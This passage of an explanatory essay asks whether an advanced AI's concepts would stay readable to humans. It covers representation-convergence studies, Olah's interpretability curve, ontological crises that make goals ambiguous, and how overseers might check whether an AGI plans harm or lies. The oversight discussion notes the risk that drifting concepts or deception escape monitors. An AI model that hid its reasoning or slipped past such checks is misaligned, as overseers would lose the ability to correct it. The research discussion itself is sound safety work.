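This agreement among models is weaker evidence about an AGI far beyond human level. The models learned from photographs and text that people had produced, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, so some of the agreement may come from people rather than from the structure of the world. Even if all very capable systems did converge, their shared concepts need not be ours. Huh and colleagues suggest that strong models resemble one another while weak models differ in their weaknesses, and people might be weak models compared with an AGI that had learned for centuries.

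### What later measurements found

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger models can appear to converge just because they are larger. A model that uses more numbers to represent each item scores higher on some measures of similarity, even when it has nothing in common with the model it is compared to. A model with more layers is also more likely to match by chance, because researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers.

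To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the pictures no longer belonged with their captions, and recorded the scores that remained. If *τ* is the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and *s* is the original score on a scale that ends at 1, the corrected score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

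Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. The more capable models agreed more about which items are close to each other, but not about the distances between them. Similarly, two people might agree that a wolf is most like a dog or a fox, yet have very different ideas of how the animal kingdom as a whole is organised.

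Researchers still disagree about how much this shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in scale and in what they compare, which makes it hard to relate their results. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the original hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, but its evidence concerns one of the weakest. The weaker claim, that capable models increasingly agree on which things are similar, seems well supported.

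*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that two systems can have similar internal structures and still represent different things. Suppose part of a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It may represent horses and sometimes mistake cows for them, or it may represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A similarity score cannot solve it, so researchers would also have to study how the network uses the representation in a task.

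The study most relevant to brain-like AGI is *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), by Li, Ma and colleagues. It trained world models, which predict what will happen next, on five simulated tasks, such as finding a way through a maze. The models used the same kind of predictor but different vision networks to process images. When the vision networks were transformers, the design behind most recent AI models, the predictors generally became more alike as they trained. Early in training, they were usually less alike than the vision networks were, so their later similarity did not come only from those networks. With a small trained adapter, layers from one predictor could work inside another, and several of these combinations still planned well.

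The model with a ResNet, a different design of vision network, remained unlike the others. It was also the worst at four of the five tasks, which might explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues think the design itself matters. If so, an AGI designed differently from a brain might keep different concepts even after learning about the same world.

People can recognize a machine's concepts only if those concepts resemble their own, and not just those of other machines. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that, if brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger and more capable models should match recordings of brain activity better. Huh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found substantial similarity between networks and brains. But brain scans are coarse, so a match may show only that models and brains organize information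 in a broadly similar way, not that a person could recognize a particular concept in the machine.

### The curve attributed to Chris Olah

Agreement between machines and people might grow for a while and then decline. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a blog post from 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a curve that Olah used to explain this. Olah was then leading a team at OpenAI that studied interpretability, or how people can understand what happens inside a neural network. Hubinger warns that the post is an interpretation of Olah's views. The curve has four stages:

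1. Very simple models are easy to understand. An example is a formula that predicts the price of a house from its size.
2. Somewhat larger models are confusing, because they are too small to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead.
3. More capable models have clearer concepts. Olah found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet.
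4. Beyond about human level, the concepts remain clear but become increasingly alien, so people find them harder to understand again.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar view before seeing Olah's. Shah guesses that AI systems ten times more intelligent than people will probably still use concepts that people can understand, and suggests leaving those systems to oversee much stronger ones. This guess is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure "ten times more intelligent". Hubinger thinks that understanding might not decline at the end if the overseer had help from AI.

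Byrnes is more doubtful about using one AGI to supervise another. He thinks that even an equally capable AGI could not read another's thoughts in real time, and that the first supervisor in such a chain would have to be safe without another AGI supervising it. Shah's proposal avoids the problem of reading thoughts in real time if the supervisors can study a stronger system slowly or ask it for explanations, but it still needs a first supervisor that is already safe.

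Later evidence supports the rise in the curve more clearly than the fall. The growing similarity between capable models fits the idea that better models have clearer concepts. AlphaZero plays chess far beyond human level and still contains many human concepts, although researchers found some of them harder to detect in its later layers. The parts of the AI-assisted Riemann proof that people have explained so far also use mostly known ideas. Neither example shows a sudden fall just beyond human level, but both come from narrow subjects with exact rules.

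Interpretability research has also been harder than the curve suggests. *The Story So Far*, an overview of its methods, reports that detailed maps of networks generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. Researchers gave up on finding a single technique that would explain everything, though the field has recently become more promising. If researchers cannot interpret a future AGI, they may lack a suitable tool rather than the concepts to understand it.

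### Added concepts and replaced concepts

An AGI could drift away from human concepts by gaining new ones or by no longer using the ones people use, and these kinds of drift have different consequences for any goal that people have given it. A system with a million unfamiliar concepts could still use the concept of a person as people do, while a system with far fewer new concepts might no longer use it.

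| What happens to the old concept | Example | Effect on a goal stated in terms of it |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps it and adds others | A doctor learns about a new disease | None |
| The system replaces it but can still tell when it applies | An astronomer still knows what "sunrise" means | The system can translate the goal |
| The system replaces it with several concepts, none of which matches it | "Hotness" becomes heat and temperature | The goal becomes ambiguous |

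*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the most serious form of this problem. An agent's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains, and its goal may refer to those things. If the agent adopts a new ontology, the old goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals.

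Suppose a system has only the 17th-century concept of hotness, and its goal is to let as little hotness as possible into a box of vaccines. It packs the box with ice and then learns the difference between heat and temperature. As the ice melts, the box absorbs heat without getting warmer, so the plan is working if "hotness" meant temperature but failing if it meant heat. The original goal doesn't determine which meaning is right, because whoever wrote it didn't distinguish the two. A person who knows that the vaccines spoil at high temperatures can tell that temperature is the right meaning, so the system would need to know the purpose behind the goal.

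Goals about people could become ambiguous in the same way. Byrnes gives the example of someone who first hears of an "em", a simulated human mind, and has to decide whether to care about it. He says he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice his own reactions. A system without similar feelings might decide differently. Wentworth thinks such a system could work out what people would value by modelling how they reason. Byrnes replies that a model good enough to do this would amount to a human-like AGI inside the larger system, which would make the larger system redundant at best.

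De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises. Continual learning might change a brain-like AGI's concepts gradually, and overseers could find this harder to notice than a sudden crisis.

New situations can also make a goal ambiguous even when no concept has changed. Byrnes asks whether it would be helpful to persuade religious fundamentalists that their god does not exist. Doing so fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest.

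### What overseers need to read

Overseers would not have to understand every concept in an AGI's world model. Carlsen's sponsors can know whether he is winning and whether he is cheating without understanding why he moved a particular pawn. An AGI's overseers most need to know whether it expects a plan to harm people and whether it is telling the truth.

One of Byrnes's ideas is to train part of the system to score its thoughts on qualities such as honesty. People would not need to read the thoughts themselves. But the scores would depend on the training examples and might be wrong in situations those examples did not cover.

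It is also hard to separate the concepts people care about from the rest. Wentworth imagines someone who designs a cheap fusion generator without thinking to ask whether it could help others build a bomb. Everyone knows what a bomb is, but seeing the connection might require unfamiliar physics. Overseers may therefore be able to describe every danger in familiar terms but still need the system's concepts to find some of them.

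Byrnes suggests helping overseers by building a huge open-source world model that people can read. In *Let's buy out Cyc for use in AGI interpretability systems*, he proposed paying the company Cycorp to release Cyc, a database of knowledge such as the fact that water falls out of an upside-down cup. A team had spent more than 35 years and over 1,000 person-years writing it by hand. Byrnes has since said that he would prefer machine learning to Cyc if it could do the job better and more cheaply. He rates the project three stars out of five, and sees perhaps a 50% chance that future programmers would either not use an excellent version or find it only slightly better than a mediocre one.

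A readable world model might help overseers measure drift, although it could not translate a concept that no human has. Overseers could regularly check which of the model's entries had a counterpart in the AGI. If the entries for "person" and "honest" still matched while the number of unmatched concepts in the AGI grew, the AGI would probably be adding concepts. If those entries stopped matching, the overseers would have reason to ask what the AGI's goals now meant.
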